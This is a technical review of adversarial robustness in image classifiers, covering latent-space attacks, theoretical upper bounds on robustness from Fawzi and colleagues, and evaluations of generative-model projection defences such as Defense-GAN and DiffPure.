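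Lu and Chen also found that deterministic autoencoders, which produce a single code instead of a distribution, resisted these attacks better than VAEs. They identified a possible trade-off between robustness and disentanglement, the separation of features that β-VAEs encourage. If this trade-off exists, a penalty that helps protect against perturbed pictures could make a model more vulnerable to altered codes. A plausible reason is that a high β moves the codes of different pictures closer together, so a change of fixed length covers more of the distance to another picture's code.

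That explanation also suggests why models are hard to compare. Suppose someone multiplies every code by 10 and adjusts the decoder to divide by 10 first. The autoencoder produces the same pictures, but an attacker needs a change ten times as large to get the same effect. A fixed budget in latent space therefore makes models with widely spread codes look more robust, unless the comparison accounts for the spread.

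Defences have to act on the decoder. Lu and Chen report that adversarial training can improve robustness to altered codes. Limiting the decoder's Lipschitz constant, as Barrett and colleagues do, also guarantees some robustness to such changes. Kuzina and colleagues correct the code by checking it against the input image, which would not work here because the receiver never has the input.

### Searching latent space to fool a classifier

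An attacker can also use someone else's decoder to attack an unrelated classifier. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) search the latent space of Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder for codes whose decoded images fool image classifiers. The attacker then gives the classifier an ordinary image file and needs no access to the classifier's internal codes.

The attack is designed for a black-box setting, so the attacker searches with a surrogate, a classifier whose parameters are known, and hopes the result transfers to other classifiers. Direct pixel perturbations often consist of fine, grainy patterns that are specific to one network and lose their effect after resizing. A decoder tends to turn a small change in the latent code into smoother, broader changes in the image, which Shaar and colleagues expected to affect more networks.

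For a picture x with the true label y, the search starts from z = enc(x) and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\ell\big(f(\tau(\mathrm{dec}(z))),\,y\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|\mathrm{dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\; 0\big)$$

Here ℓ is the surrogate's error, so the first term rewards wrong answers. The transformation τ randomly resizes and crops the image, to stop the search from finding a perturbation that works at only one size. The second term penalises pixels that have changed by more than ε = 16/255. The search takes 150 steps and smooths the change in the code every ten steps to remove small blemishes.

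Shaar and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images on nine classifiers. The table shows the average attack success rate, including attacks on the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Latent Transfer Attack | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4 | 90.6 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4 | 79.3 |

All three surrogates are convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels step by step. The largest gains came on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time on four transformer-based models, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier method. On the four other convolutional networks, it averaged 90.9%, while an earlier attack called P2FA averaged 94.5%. The new attack is therefore most useful when the target differs greatly from the surrogate. Against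 defences that clean the picture first, it also outperformed earlier attacks by up to 34.3 percentage points.

The comparison does not hold perturbation size strictly equal, because attacks on pixels normally enforce the budget exactly, whereas this one only penalizes exceeding it. With λ = 10, if a tenth of the pixels exceed the limit by 0.1, the penalty is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Reducing the surrogate's confidence in the right answer from 90% to 10% increases its error by about 2.2. This gain is much larger than the penalty, so the search can exceed the budget and still improve its objective. Some pixels may exceed the budget before the search begins, because encoding and decoding a picture changes it slightly.

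Shaar and colleagues used a penalty instead of clipping each pixel to the limit because a clipped image may not correspond to any latent code, and encoding it again would not restore the same change. If the decoder counts as the generator, each successful attack also gives an upper bound on in-distribution robustness, since every image in the search comes from the decoder. But the decoder can turn unusual codes into images unlike ordinary photographs, so "in-distribution" would cover much more than the images a classifier normally receives.

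## Upper bounds for linear and quadratic classifiers

An attack tests one model, and a better-trained model might resist it. Showing that a limit on robustness holds however a classifier is trained requires a proof. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved such limits for two simple families, linear and quadratic classifiers, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. A linear classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, and a quadratic classifier by a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixels.

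There are two classes, + and −, and the sign of the score f(x) gives the predicted class, so the boundary between them lies where the score is zero. The bounds concern the unconstrained robustness r_unc(x), measured in the ℓ2 norm and averaged over the data:

$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{unc}}(x)\right]$$

The bounds also depend on M, the largest ℓ2 length of any input, and R(f), the classifier's error rate. The error rate matters because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless.

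### From scores to distances

A low score usually suggests that the boundary is near, but a score can also stay low across a wide, flat region. Fawzi and colleagues rule this out with an error-bound assumption, which says that a point with a small score must lie close to the boundary. Formally, there are constants τ > 0 and 0 < γ ≤ 1 such that every x of length at most M satisfies

$$r_{\text{unc}}(x) \le \tau\,|f(x)|^{\gamma}$$

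For example, the one-dimensional score f(x) = x³ has its boundary at 0. The point x = 0.1 has a score of only 0.001 but lies 0.1 from the boundary, so the assumption holds with τ = 1 and γ = 1/3.

Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of the two classes, E₊ and E₋ the averages within them, and ‖f‖∞ the largest absolute score. The general lemma is

$$\rho(f) \le 4^{1-\gamma}\,\tau\,\Big(p_+\mathbb{E}_+[f(x)] - p_-\mathbb{E}_-[f(x)] + 2\|f\|_\infty R(f)\Big)^{\gamma}$$

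A short argument leads to it:

1. By the assumption, the average robustness is at most τ times the average of |f(x)|^γ.
2. Because γ is at most 1, the average of |f(x)|^γ is at most the average of |f(x)|, raised to the power γ. This is Jensen's inequality.
3. Multiply each score by the true label, +1 or −1. For a correctly classified input, the product equals |f(x)|. For a misclassified one it equals −|f(x)|, which is too low by 2|f(x)|, and so by at most 2‖f‖∞.
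4. Averaging over all inputs therefore bounds the average of |f(x)| by the expression in the large brackets.

This version of the argument does not need the factor 4^(1−γ). The original proof introduces it by splitting the data into four groups and applying Jensen's inequality to each. The factor equals 1 for linear classifiers, where γ = 1, but it doubles the bound for quadratic ones.

### Linear classifiers and the distance between class means

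For a linear classifier f(x) = wᵀx, the distance to the boundary is exactly |wᵀx|/‖w‖, so τ = 1/‖w‖ and γ = 1. No score can exceed M‖w‖. If the classes are equally common and have means x̄₊ and x̄₋, the lemma gives

$$\rho(f) \le \frac{w^\top(\bar x_+ - \bar x_-)}{2\|w\|} + 2M R(f) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\bar x_+ - \bar x_-\|_2 + 2M R(f)$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, wᵀv ≤ ‖w‖‖v‖. If the means are 0.4 apart, M = 1 and the classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs, its average robustness is at most 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. Adding an intercept, f(x) = wᵀx + b, doubles the error term to 4MR(f).

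The distance between the class means measures how well a linear classifier can distinguish the classes. It is often small for photographs, because objects appear in many positions and poses, and averaging blurs them together. When the distance is small, a linear classifier may still be accurate, but it cannot be robust.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with square images of m pixels. Each image in the first class contains one vertical line, and each image in the second contains one horizontal line. Pixels on the line have the value 1 and the rest are 0, except that every pixel in a vertical image is then brighter by a small amount a and every pixel in a horizontal image is darker by a. A person would sort the images by the direction of the line, but a linear classifier can use the overall brightness:

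$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i - 1$$

A vertical line has √m pixels, so the values in a vertical image add up to √m + ma and the score is √m·a. A horizontal image scores −√m·a. The classifier labels every image correctly, but because its weight vector has length 1, every image lies √m·a from the boundary. With a = 0.1/√m, this distance is 0.1 for images of any size. In a 25-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.02 is enough to reach the boundary.

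No other linear classifier with perfect accuracy is more robust than the brightness rule. Averaged over all positions of the line, the mean image of each class is uniformly grey, and the two means differ by 2a in each pixel. Half the distance between them is therefore √m·a, which equals the robustness of the brightness rule.

### Quadratic classifiers and second moments

With four pixels, a quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line. Number the left column 1 and 2 from top to bottom, and the right column 3 and 4. The classifier is

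$$f_{\text{quad}}(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4 = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$$

The second form shows that adding the same brightness to every pixel does not change the score. Vertical images score 1 and horizontal images score −1. The smallest change that moves a line in the left column to the boundary subtracts 0.5 from the bottom-left pixel and adds 0.5 to the top-right one. Its length is 1/√2, or about 0.71, compared with 0.1 for the brightness rule at the same setting. Apart from the brightness shift, the altered image is halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line, so a person could not classify it with confidence either.

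The general quadratic bound covers classifiers f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues. From a point with a positive score, moving a distance t along the eigenvector of the most negative eigenvalue, λ_min, lowers the score by at least |λ_min|t² in at least one of the two directions. The boundary is therefore at most √(f(x)/|λ_min|) away, which gives γ = 1/2. The same argument with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, covers negative scores.

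In place of class means, the bound uses the second-moment matrices C₊ and C₋, which contain the average product of every pair of pixels in each class. Let s ≥ 1 be a limit on the ratio between |λ_min| and λ_max, whichever is larger. Then

$$\rho(f) \le 2\sqrt{s\left(\|p_+C_+ - p_-C_-\|_* + 2M^2R(f)\right)}$$

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The preprint has M instead of M² because it bounds |xᵀAx| by ‖A‖M, where ‖A‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. The correct bound is ‖A‖M²: if ‖A‖ = 1 and x has length 2, the score can be 4, not 2. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2017) repeated the slip in the journal version, which has the same title. It does no harm if M is at most 1, as in their tests on real images, or if the classifier makes no errors.

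When two classes have nearly the same mean but very different second moments, the upper bound for quadratic classifiers is much higher than the one for linear classifiers, as in the line example. The quadratic bound can also be loose. For the four-pixel images with a = 0.05, it is about 2.2, three times the robustness of f_quad.

### Why random noise does less damage

Only the component of a perturbation along the weight vector w can change a linear classifier's score, so an attacker puts the whole perturbation in that direction. A random perturbation of length η in m dimensions typically has a component of only about η/√m along w, so it needs a length of about √m·r to cross a boundary at distance r. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, that is about 28 times the length an attacker needs.

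The exact multiple depends on how often the noise has to succeed. If α is the required probability of a changed label, and α is below 1/12, Fawzi and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\sqrt m}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\alpha)}}\;\rho(f) \;\le\; \rho_{\text{random}}(f) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt m}{\sqrt{1-12\alpha}}\;\rho(f)$$

where ρ_random is the average length of noise needed. For α = 1% and 784 pixels, the noise must be between about 9 and 30 times as long as the adversarial perturbation. A Gaussian approximation puts the figure near 12, because a 1% chance corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations and 28/2.33 is about 12.

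The same gap exists for curved boundaries if they are flat enough. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker who chooses the best perturbation within a random k-dimensional subspace of the m-dimensional input space. The perturbation must then be about √(m/k) times as long as the unrestricted minimum. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long, which may still be hard to see. Fawzi et al. tested the formula on four image networks, including two trained on ImageNet. Even at 1% of the dimensions, the average length was within 10% of the prediction. They inferred that the networks' boundaries are nearly flat close to the data, and supported this with two-dimensional slices because curvature is hard to measure.

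*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues that in high dimensions, robustness to random noise typically occurs together with vulnerability to small adversarial changes. Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can resist attacks.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues tested the theory with support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes using a boundary with a wide margin. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, while a polynomial SVM can have a curved one. A radial SVM bases its boundary on distances to training images, and the boundary is more flexible when the kernel width is smaller. One task was to tell the MNIST digits 4 and 5 apart, using 2,000 training images, and the other was to tell aeroplanes from cars in 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers scaled every image vector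 to length 1.

| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Radial, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Radial, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The random noise needed to change 1% of the linear SVM's labels was almost as long as the images themselves, at 0.97 for the digits and 0.94 for the photographs. These lengths are about 12 and 24 times those of the adversarial perturbations, as the Gaussian approximation predicts for images with 784 and 3,072 dimensions.

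On the digits, the more flexible classifiers were clearly more robust, and the best radial SVM was four times as robust as the linear one. However, the figures for the curved classifiers come from an approximate search and may be too high.

The bounds explain less of these results, because the linear SVM's training errors raise them to several times the measured robustness. For a linear classifier with no errors, the limit is 0.14 on the digits and 0.06 on the photographs. The SVM misclassified 4.8% of the training digits and 14.5% of the training photographs, which raises the limits to about 0.24 and 0.35 even without an intercept.

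Fawzi and colleagues also needed a threshold below which a perturbation surely leaves the true class unchanged. They chose a tenth of the distance between the classes, which is 0.072 for the digits and 0.039 for the photographs. On both datasets, the upper bound for linear classifiers exceeds this threshold even if the classifier makes no errors, so the theorem alone does not prove that linear classifiers fail by this standard.

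The quadratic limits are weaker still, at 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, again with no errors. Erasing an image completely is a change of length 1 and brings any score of the form xᵀAx to zero, so a limit of 1.4 rules out no such classifier. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 lowers the limits to 0.7 and 0.44, which are close to the distances between the classes. A classifier that labels every training image correctly cannot have robustness greater than those distances, because turning an image into its nearest neighbour from the other class changes the label.

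### Is a lack of flexibility to blame?

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) argued in *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, a workshop version of their work, that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are highly nonlinear.

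The line example shows that this can happen, and the digit results are consistent with it. The photograph results fit less well, because the quadratic SVM cut the training error from 14.5% to 4.2% but was no more robust than the linear one. Fawzi and colleagues respond that a still more flexible family or better training might help. That may be true, but it means flexibility alone is not enough. They also acknowledge that a higher upper bound for quadratic classifiers does not make every quadratic classifier more robust than every linear one.

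Their experiments with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave similarly mixed results. They kept the error rate at about 35% and varied the size of the network. Adding a second layer made the network noticeably more robust, but a third added little, and widening a one-layer network had almost no effect. On ImageNet, perturbations averaging 0.3% of the image's length could fool two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

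Training can greatly affect a linear classifier's robustness. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in the linear bound is tight only if w points from one class mean to the other. If w is at an angle θ to that direction, the first term shrinks to ½‖x̄₊ − x̄₋‖ cos θ, which at 80° is about a sixth of its full value. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) bases its explanation on this angle. With little regularisation, a linear SVM can tilt its boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary, which barely affects accuracy but brings the boundary very close to the data. Stronger regularisation reduced the problem in the paper's experiments, so in this case the classifier had too much freedom to fit the training data.

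Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier is robust. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is noise, and the right half is entirely black or entirely white. This is consistent with the linear bound, because half the distance between the means is about 35. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, which anyone would notice.

In other cases, flexibility cannot help. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the best classifier under attack for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and it is linear. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a proof that, for some learning problems, a robust classifier exists but is too hard for statistical-query algorithms to find. These algorithms learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples.

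The answer also depends on which attacks count. The 2015 bounds treat any changed prediction as a successful attack, even if the true class changes too. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) consider only perturbations that leave the score of the true linear rule unchanged. If the learned weights are at an angle φ to the true ones, the shortest such perturbation that changes the prediction is 1/sin φ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. At 30° it is twice as long, and if the two directions coincide, no such attack exists. In their analysis, extra parameters can improve overall robustness but make some inputs more vulnerable. The effect depends on the measure used and on how many parameters the model already has.

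The 2015 work gives no numerical limit for deep networks. A network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear, so the error-bound assumption holds on a bounded region with γ = 1, but nobody had worked out a useful value of τ. If the score can rise as slowly as 0.01 per unit of distance, τ is at least 100 and the bound may be too loose to be useful. The lemma also contains the network's own average scores, which would have to be replaced by a property of the data, as they are by the class means in the linear case.

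Many networks end in a linear classifier, but applying the linear bound there would limit distances between the features that the earlier layers compute. Fawzi and colleagues point out that these distances do not translate easily into distances between images. The evidence that deep networks lack flexibility is therefore experimental, and a limit that covers them has to come from assumptions about the data instead of the classifier.

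## An upper bound for every classifier when a smooth generator produces the data

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, the 2018 source of the three robustness measures defined earlier, makes assumptions only about the data. The classifier can be anything, including a deep network, a lookup table or a person. Fawzi and colleagues assume only that the latent codes are Gaussian, as introduced earlier, and that the generator g is smooth, meaning that a short move in latent space changes the image only a little.

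A modulus of continuity ω makes "smooth" precise. It is an increasing function that limits the distance between two images, given the distance between their codes:

$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le \omega\big(\|z - z'\|_2\big)$$

A generator with Lipschitz constant L has ω(t) = Lt, but the more general form also allows jumps. If ω(t) = 0.5 + 2t, two almost identical codes can produce images 0.5 apart, as might happen where a generator switches from one kind of object to another. A latent move of length ω⁻¹(η) changes the image by at most η. In this example ω⁻¹(2.5) = 1, so a move of length 1 never changes the image by more than 2.5.

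### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

For d = 2, the codes can be pictured as a cloud of dots, dense in the middle and thinning out in all directions. If a region contains the half of the dots to the left of a straight line through the centre, widening it by a distance of 1 raises its share to 84%. If the region is a disc around the centre that contains half of the dots, the same widening raises its share to 91%. No region that starts with half of the dots gains fewer dots from this widening than the one with the straight boundary.

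The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to any number of dimensions and any starting probability. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved it in the 1970s, as did Borell independently. Let A be a set of codes, and let A_t contain every code within a distance t of A. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian number, so that Φ(1) is about 0.84. Then

$$\Pr(z \in A) = \Phi(a) \quad \text{implies} \quad \Pr(z \in A_t) \ge \Phi(a+t)$$

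The two sides are equal when A is a half-space, which means everything on one side of a flat boundary.

The inequality does not depend on the dimension d, but the length of a typical code grows like √d. Widening any set of probability ½ by a distance of 2 covers at least 97.7% of the codes. That distance is a fifth of a typical code's length in 100 dimensions and a fiftieth in 10,000. In high dimensions, nearly every code is therefore very close, relative to a typical code's length, to any set that contains half of them. This effect, called concentration of measure, makes classifiers vulnerable to small perturbations.

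### From latent space to images

Suppose the classifier f puts a share p_i of the images in class i. Fawzi and colleagues prove their main theorem as follows:

1. Give each code z the label of its image, f(g(z)). This divides latent space into K regions, and region i has probability p_i.
2. Pick one class i and let A be all the codes in the other classes. Its probability is 1 − p_i. Set a_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), so that this probability equals Φ(a_i).
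3. Widen A by t = ω⁻¹(η). The widened set has a probability of at least Φ(a_i + t). The codes it has gained all belong to class i, and their probability is at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i).
4. Each of these codes lies within t of a code with a different label (or as close to that as one likes). Because g is smooth, the two images are at most η apart, so the first image has an in-distribution robustness of at most η.
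5. Add up the shares for all K classes. The sum counts no code twice, because each code has only one label.

The result is Theorem 1:

$$\Pr\big(r_{\text{in}}(x) \le \eta\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\Phi\big(a_i + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\big) - \Phi(a_i)\Big)$$

The same upper bound applies to unconstrained robustness, which is never greater than in-distribution robustness. For latent robustness, the theorem holds with η in place of ω⁻¹(η) and does not require the generator to be smooth.

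If no class contains more than half of the images, a simpler bound follows:

$$\Pr\big(r_{\text{in}}(x) \le \eta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}$$

For a generator with Lipschitz constant L, setting η = 2L gives a bound of 0.83, so at least 83% of images have a differently labelled image within a distance of 2L, whatever the classifier. The simpler bound is somewhat looser, and it is negative, and therefore uninformative, when ω⁻¹(η) is below about 0.67.

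With K ≥ 5 equally common classes, the bound becomes

$$\Pr\big(r_{\text{in}}(x) \le \eta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)\sqrt{\ln\left(K^2/(4\pi \ln K)\right)}}$$

The paper prints η instead of ω⁻¹(η) in the last exponent, which is correct only if ω leaves distances unchanged.

The condition on class sizes is necessary. If a two-class classifier gives 99% of images the same label and ω⁻¹(η) = 1, Theorem 1 guarantees that at least 9% of images are within η of a change of label, compared with at least 68% for two equal classes. If every image gets the same label, the theorem places no limit on robustness.

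### Ten classes and 100 latent dimensions

For any classifier with ten equally common classes, a_i = Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282. At least a quarter of the codes lie within a distance t of another class once 10 × (Φ(1.282 + t) − 0.9) reaches 0.25, which requires Φ(1.282 + t) = 0.925, so t = 0.158. With d = 100, a typical code has a length of about 10, so this distance is about 1.6% of its length.

The limit falls slowly as the number of classes grows. The table gives the latent distances within which the theorem guarantees a change of label for a quarter and for half of the codes.

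| Equal classes | A quarter of codes | Half of codes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.674 |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.363 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.249 |
| 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.200 |

These distances are the same for every d, but a typical code gets longer as d grows, so they become a smaller share of its length. For ten classes, the quarter mark is 1.6% of the typical length at d = 100, 0.5% at d = 1,000 and 0.16% at d = 10,000.

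Whether images become equally vulnerable depends on the generator. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that a typical image is as long as a typical code, and conclude that small adversarial perturbations exist whenever L is much smaller than √d. A conference reviewer of their paper questioned whether L can stay constant while d grows. A generator that outputs only the first 100 numbers of its code supports this concern. Raising d from 100 to 1,000 adds 900 numbers that don't affect the image. The quarter mark drops to 0.5% of the code's length but stays at 1.6% of the image's length. The scaling increases L by a factor of √10, which exactly cancels the effect of the higher dimension. A large d therefore matters only if the generator uses all its dimensions and no direction dominates.

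### Which classifiers come closest to the limit

Two classes reach the bound exactly if a flat boundary separates them in latent space and the generator stretches all distances as much as ω allows. The generator can map this flat boundary to a strongly curved one in image space. Fawzi and colleagues infer that a robust classifier should have nearly linear boundaries in latent space. These differ from the linear boundaries in pixel space that limited the classifiers in the 2015 work.

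They suggest that the bound is also exact for more than two classes with linear boundaries, but this cannot be quite right, because exactness would require every class to be a half-space. Two half-spaces that do not overlap have parallel boundaries, and a third class would have to lie in the slab between them, so it could not be a half-space.

*Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) later gave the best division for three or more equal classes. It uses a theorem by Milman and Neeman, which shows that the boundaries between K equal classes are shortest when each class contains the codes closest to one of K equally spaced points. The result holds for up to d + 1 classes. With three classes, the division is three wedges that meet at 120°. For a small latent distance t, about 1.20t of the codes lie within t of another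 class, whereas Theorem 1 guarantees only 1.09t. Theorem 1's limit on robustness is therefore correct but slightly too generous in this case. Issenhuth and colleagues also found that better GANs tend to arrange their classes in roughly this pattern, so linear boundaries in latent space are a realistic goal for images from such generators.

A checkerboard is at the other extreme. Round each of the d numbers in a code down to a whole number, add them up, and assign the code to one class if the sum is even and to the other if it is odd. Each class still has probability ½, but a code can change class by crossing a boundary in any of its d coordinates. For η up to ½, the share of codes within a distance η of a change is at least

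$$1 - (1-\eta)^d$$

With d = 100 and η = 0.01, this is 63%, compared with 0.8% for a single flat boundary. A quarter of the codes are within 0.003 of a change of class, and the corresponding distance for the flat boundary is more than 100 times as large. A classifier that splits its classes into many separate pieces can therefore be far less robust than Theorem 1 requires.

### Replacing an image with the nearest generated one

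An attacker who may use any image, including those the generator never produces, often needs a much smaller perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues describe a change to the classifier that removes most of this advantage. The new classifier finds the generated image nearest to its input and returns the label that f gives to that image:

$$\tilde f(x) = f\big(g(z^*)\big), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|g(z) - x\|$$

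The two classifiers assign the same labels to generated images. The new classifier's unconstrained robustness is at least half the in-distribution robustness of f (Theorem 2).

To see why, suppose an attacker changes a generated image x into x′, and let y be the generated image nearest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, y is at least as close to x′ as x is. The distance from x to y is therefore at most twice the length of the perturbation. If the label has changed, y has a different label from x, so the distance between them is at least r_in(x) and the length of the perturbation is at least r_in(x)/2.

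In the earlier example, where the generator's images lie on a circle, a tiny misclassified region just outside the circle reduced the unconstrained robustness at (1, 0) almost to zero. The nearest-point rule classifies this region correctly, because the nearest points on the circle have the right label. The attacker must then move a distance of 1, to the centre, which is more than the guaranteed minimum of √2/2, or about 0.71.

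Theorem 2 also means that a limit covering all classifiers can be at most twice as strict for unconstrained robustness as for in-distribution robustness.

### Projection defences under attack

Several defences try to apply the nearest-point rule. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) searches for the code whose image is closest to the input, taking a fixed number of gradient steps from each of several random codes. The classifier then receives the generated image instead of the input. The search can stop at a poor match because the distance has many local minima. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method protected classifiers well against the attacks tested in the paper.

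Later attacks were much more successful. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a search for images from the generator that are close to the original but have a different label. A perfect projection would return such an image unchanged. Theorem 2 offers no protection against this in-distribution attack, because the nearest-point rule does not change in-distribution robustness. Defense-GAN's imperfect search altered many of these images, so the attack did not transfer directly to the actual defense. A second attack computed gradients as if the projection left its input unchanged, and it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

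In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised in 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues broke Defense-GAN almost completely. They searched latent space for a generated image that stayed within the budget of the original and kept its wrong label even after they added random noise to imitate the errors in Defense-GAN's projection. The earlier attack had reduced accuracy on MNIST from the claimed 96% to 55%, and theirs reduced it to 3% with the same budget. However, by the paper's formula, that budget allows an ℓ2 change of about 4.0, which is more than the average distortion in any of the MNIST attacks by Kos and colleagues.

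Jalal and colleagues then used a similar search in adversarial training to find pairs of codes whose images are close together but get different labels. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, this raised accuracy on MNIST digits attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 from a previous best of 91.9% to 96.3%. Unlike projection, such training can improve in-distribution robustness.

Projection has another weakness when the generator does not match the data. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) prove in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* that when data lie in several separate pieces, such as one per class, a continuous generator with a single Gaussian latent distribution cannot reproduce them without also generating points between them. The generated image nearest to an input may then be one of these points, where the classifier's label means little.

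Defences based on other generative models have had similar problems. PixelDefend, which used a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and the attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cut this to 9%. Most newer defences, such as DiffPure, clean the input with a diffusion model. *ADBM* (2024) reports a stricter test of DiffPure at a budget of 8/255, in which adding more noise raised accuracy under attack from 42% to 49% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 88%.

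That improves on Defense-GAN, but the improvement depends on the attack. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion defences had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that makes smooth changes over large areas and has no fixed norm budget. Two newer variants did much better. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes defences based on generative models as particularly weak against attackers who can compute accurate gradients through the whole cleaning process, a computation that needs a lot of memory.

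Diffusion defences are also not true projections. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) concludes that cleaning methods rarely restore the original input and mostly smooth the perturbation. The guarantee in Theorem 2 requires the exact nearest image, so it does not cover diffusion defences.

### One perturbation for two classifiers

Theorem 3 gives a condition under which two classifiers, f and h, must share adversarial perturbations. Suppose f and h disagree on at most a share u of the generated images, and that no class of f has a probability above ½ − u. Then the share of images for which a single perturbation of length at most η changes both labels is at least

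$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2u$$

If two classifiers each have an error rate of 2%, they disagree on at most 4% of images. At ω⁻¹(η) = 2, at least 83% − 8% = 75% of images have a shared perturbation.

The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality to the set of codes that neither classifier puts in class i. This set contains at least half of all codes, so most codes in class i lie close to it. Moving a code from class i into this set changes both classifiers' labels, though not necessarily to the same wrong one. The perturbation can also differ from image to image.

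This helps explain why black-box attacks through a surrogate, such as the Latent Transfer Attack, can work. But the theorem guarantees shared perturbations only at sizes near the general limit. Attackers also find much smaller perturbations that transfer, and those must have another cause, such as similar training data or network designs.

### When the generator only approximates the data

Theorem 4 allows for the error in a trained generator, measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance between real and generated images when they are paired up in the best possible way. If the distance is at most Δ and ω is concave, the average unconstrained robustness on the real images satisfies

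$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{unc}}(x)\right] \le \omega\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{e^{-a_i^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} - a_i\,\Phi(-a_i)\right)\right) + \Delta$$

In the argument, an attacker starts from a real image and moves to its generated partner, a distance of Δ on average. If the partner has a different label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker continues to the nearest generated image with a different label. The sum inside ω is an upper limit on the average latent robustness.

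For ten equal classes, the sum is 0.47. With L = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the average robustness is at most 0.57. The paper also gives a shorter formula for K equal classes, ln(4π ln K)/√(2 ln K), but for ten classes it gives 1.57 instead of 0.47. Both fall towards zero as K grows, though only logarithmically.

The error Δ can easily dominate the bound. If real images differ from their generated partners by 10% of their length on average, the bound cannot rule out an average robustness of 10%, however smooth the generator is. A generator can produce convincing pictures and still have an error this large. Theorem 4 therefore keeps the result useful when the mismatch is small, but it implies little about a real dataset unless someone can show that Δ is small.

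### Tests on house numbers and small photographs

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with the robustness of trained networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained a DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, with d = 100. They searched for the smallest perturbations that change a network's prediction using DeepFool, an attack that moves an input step by step towards the nearest decision boundary. The generated images need no true labels because only a change in the prediction matters.

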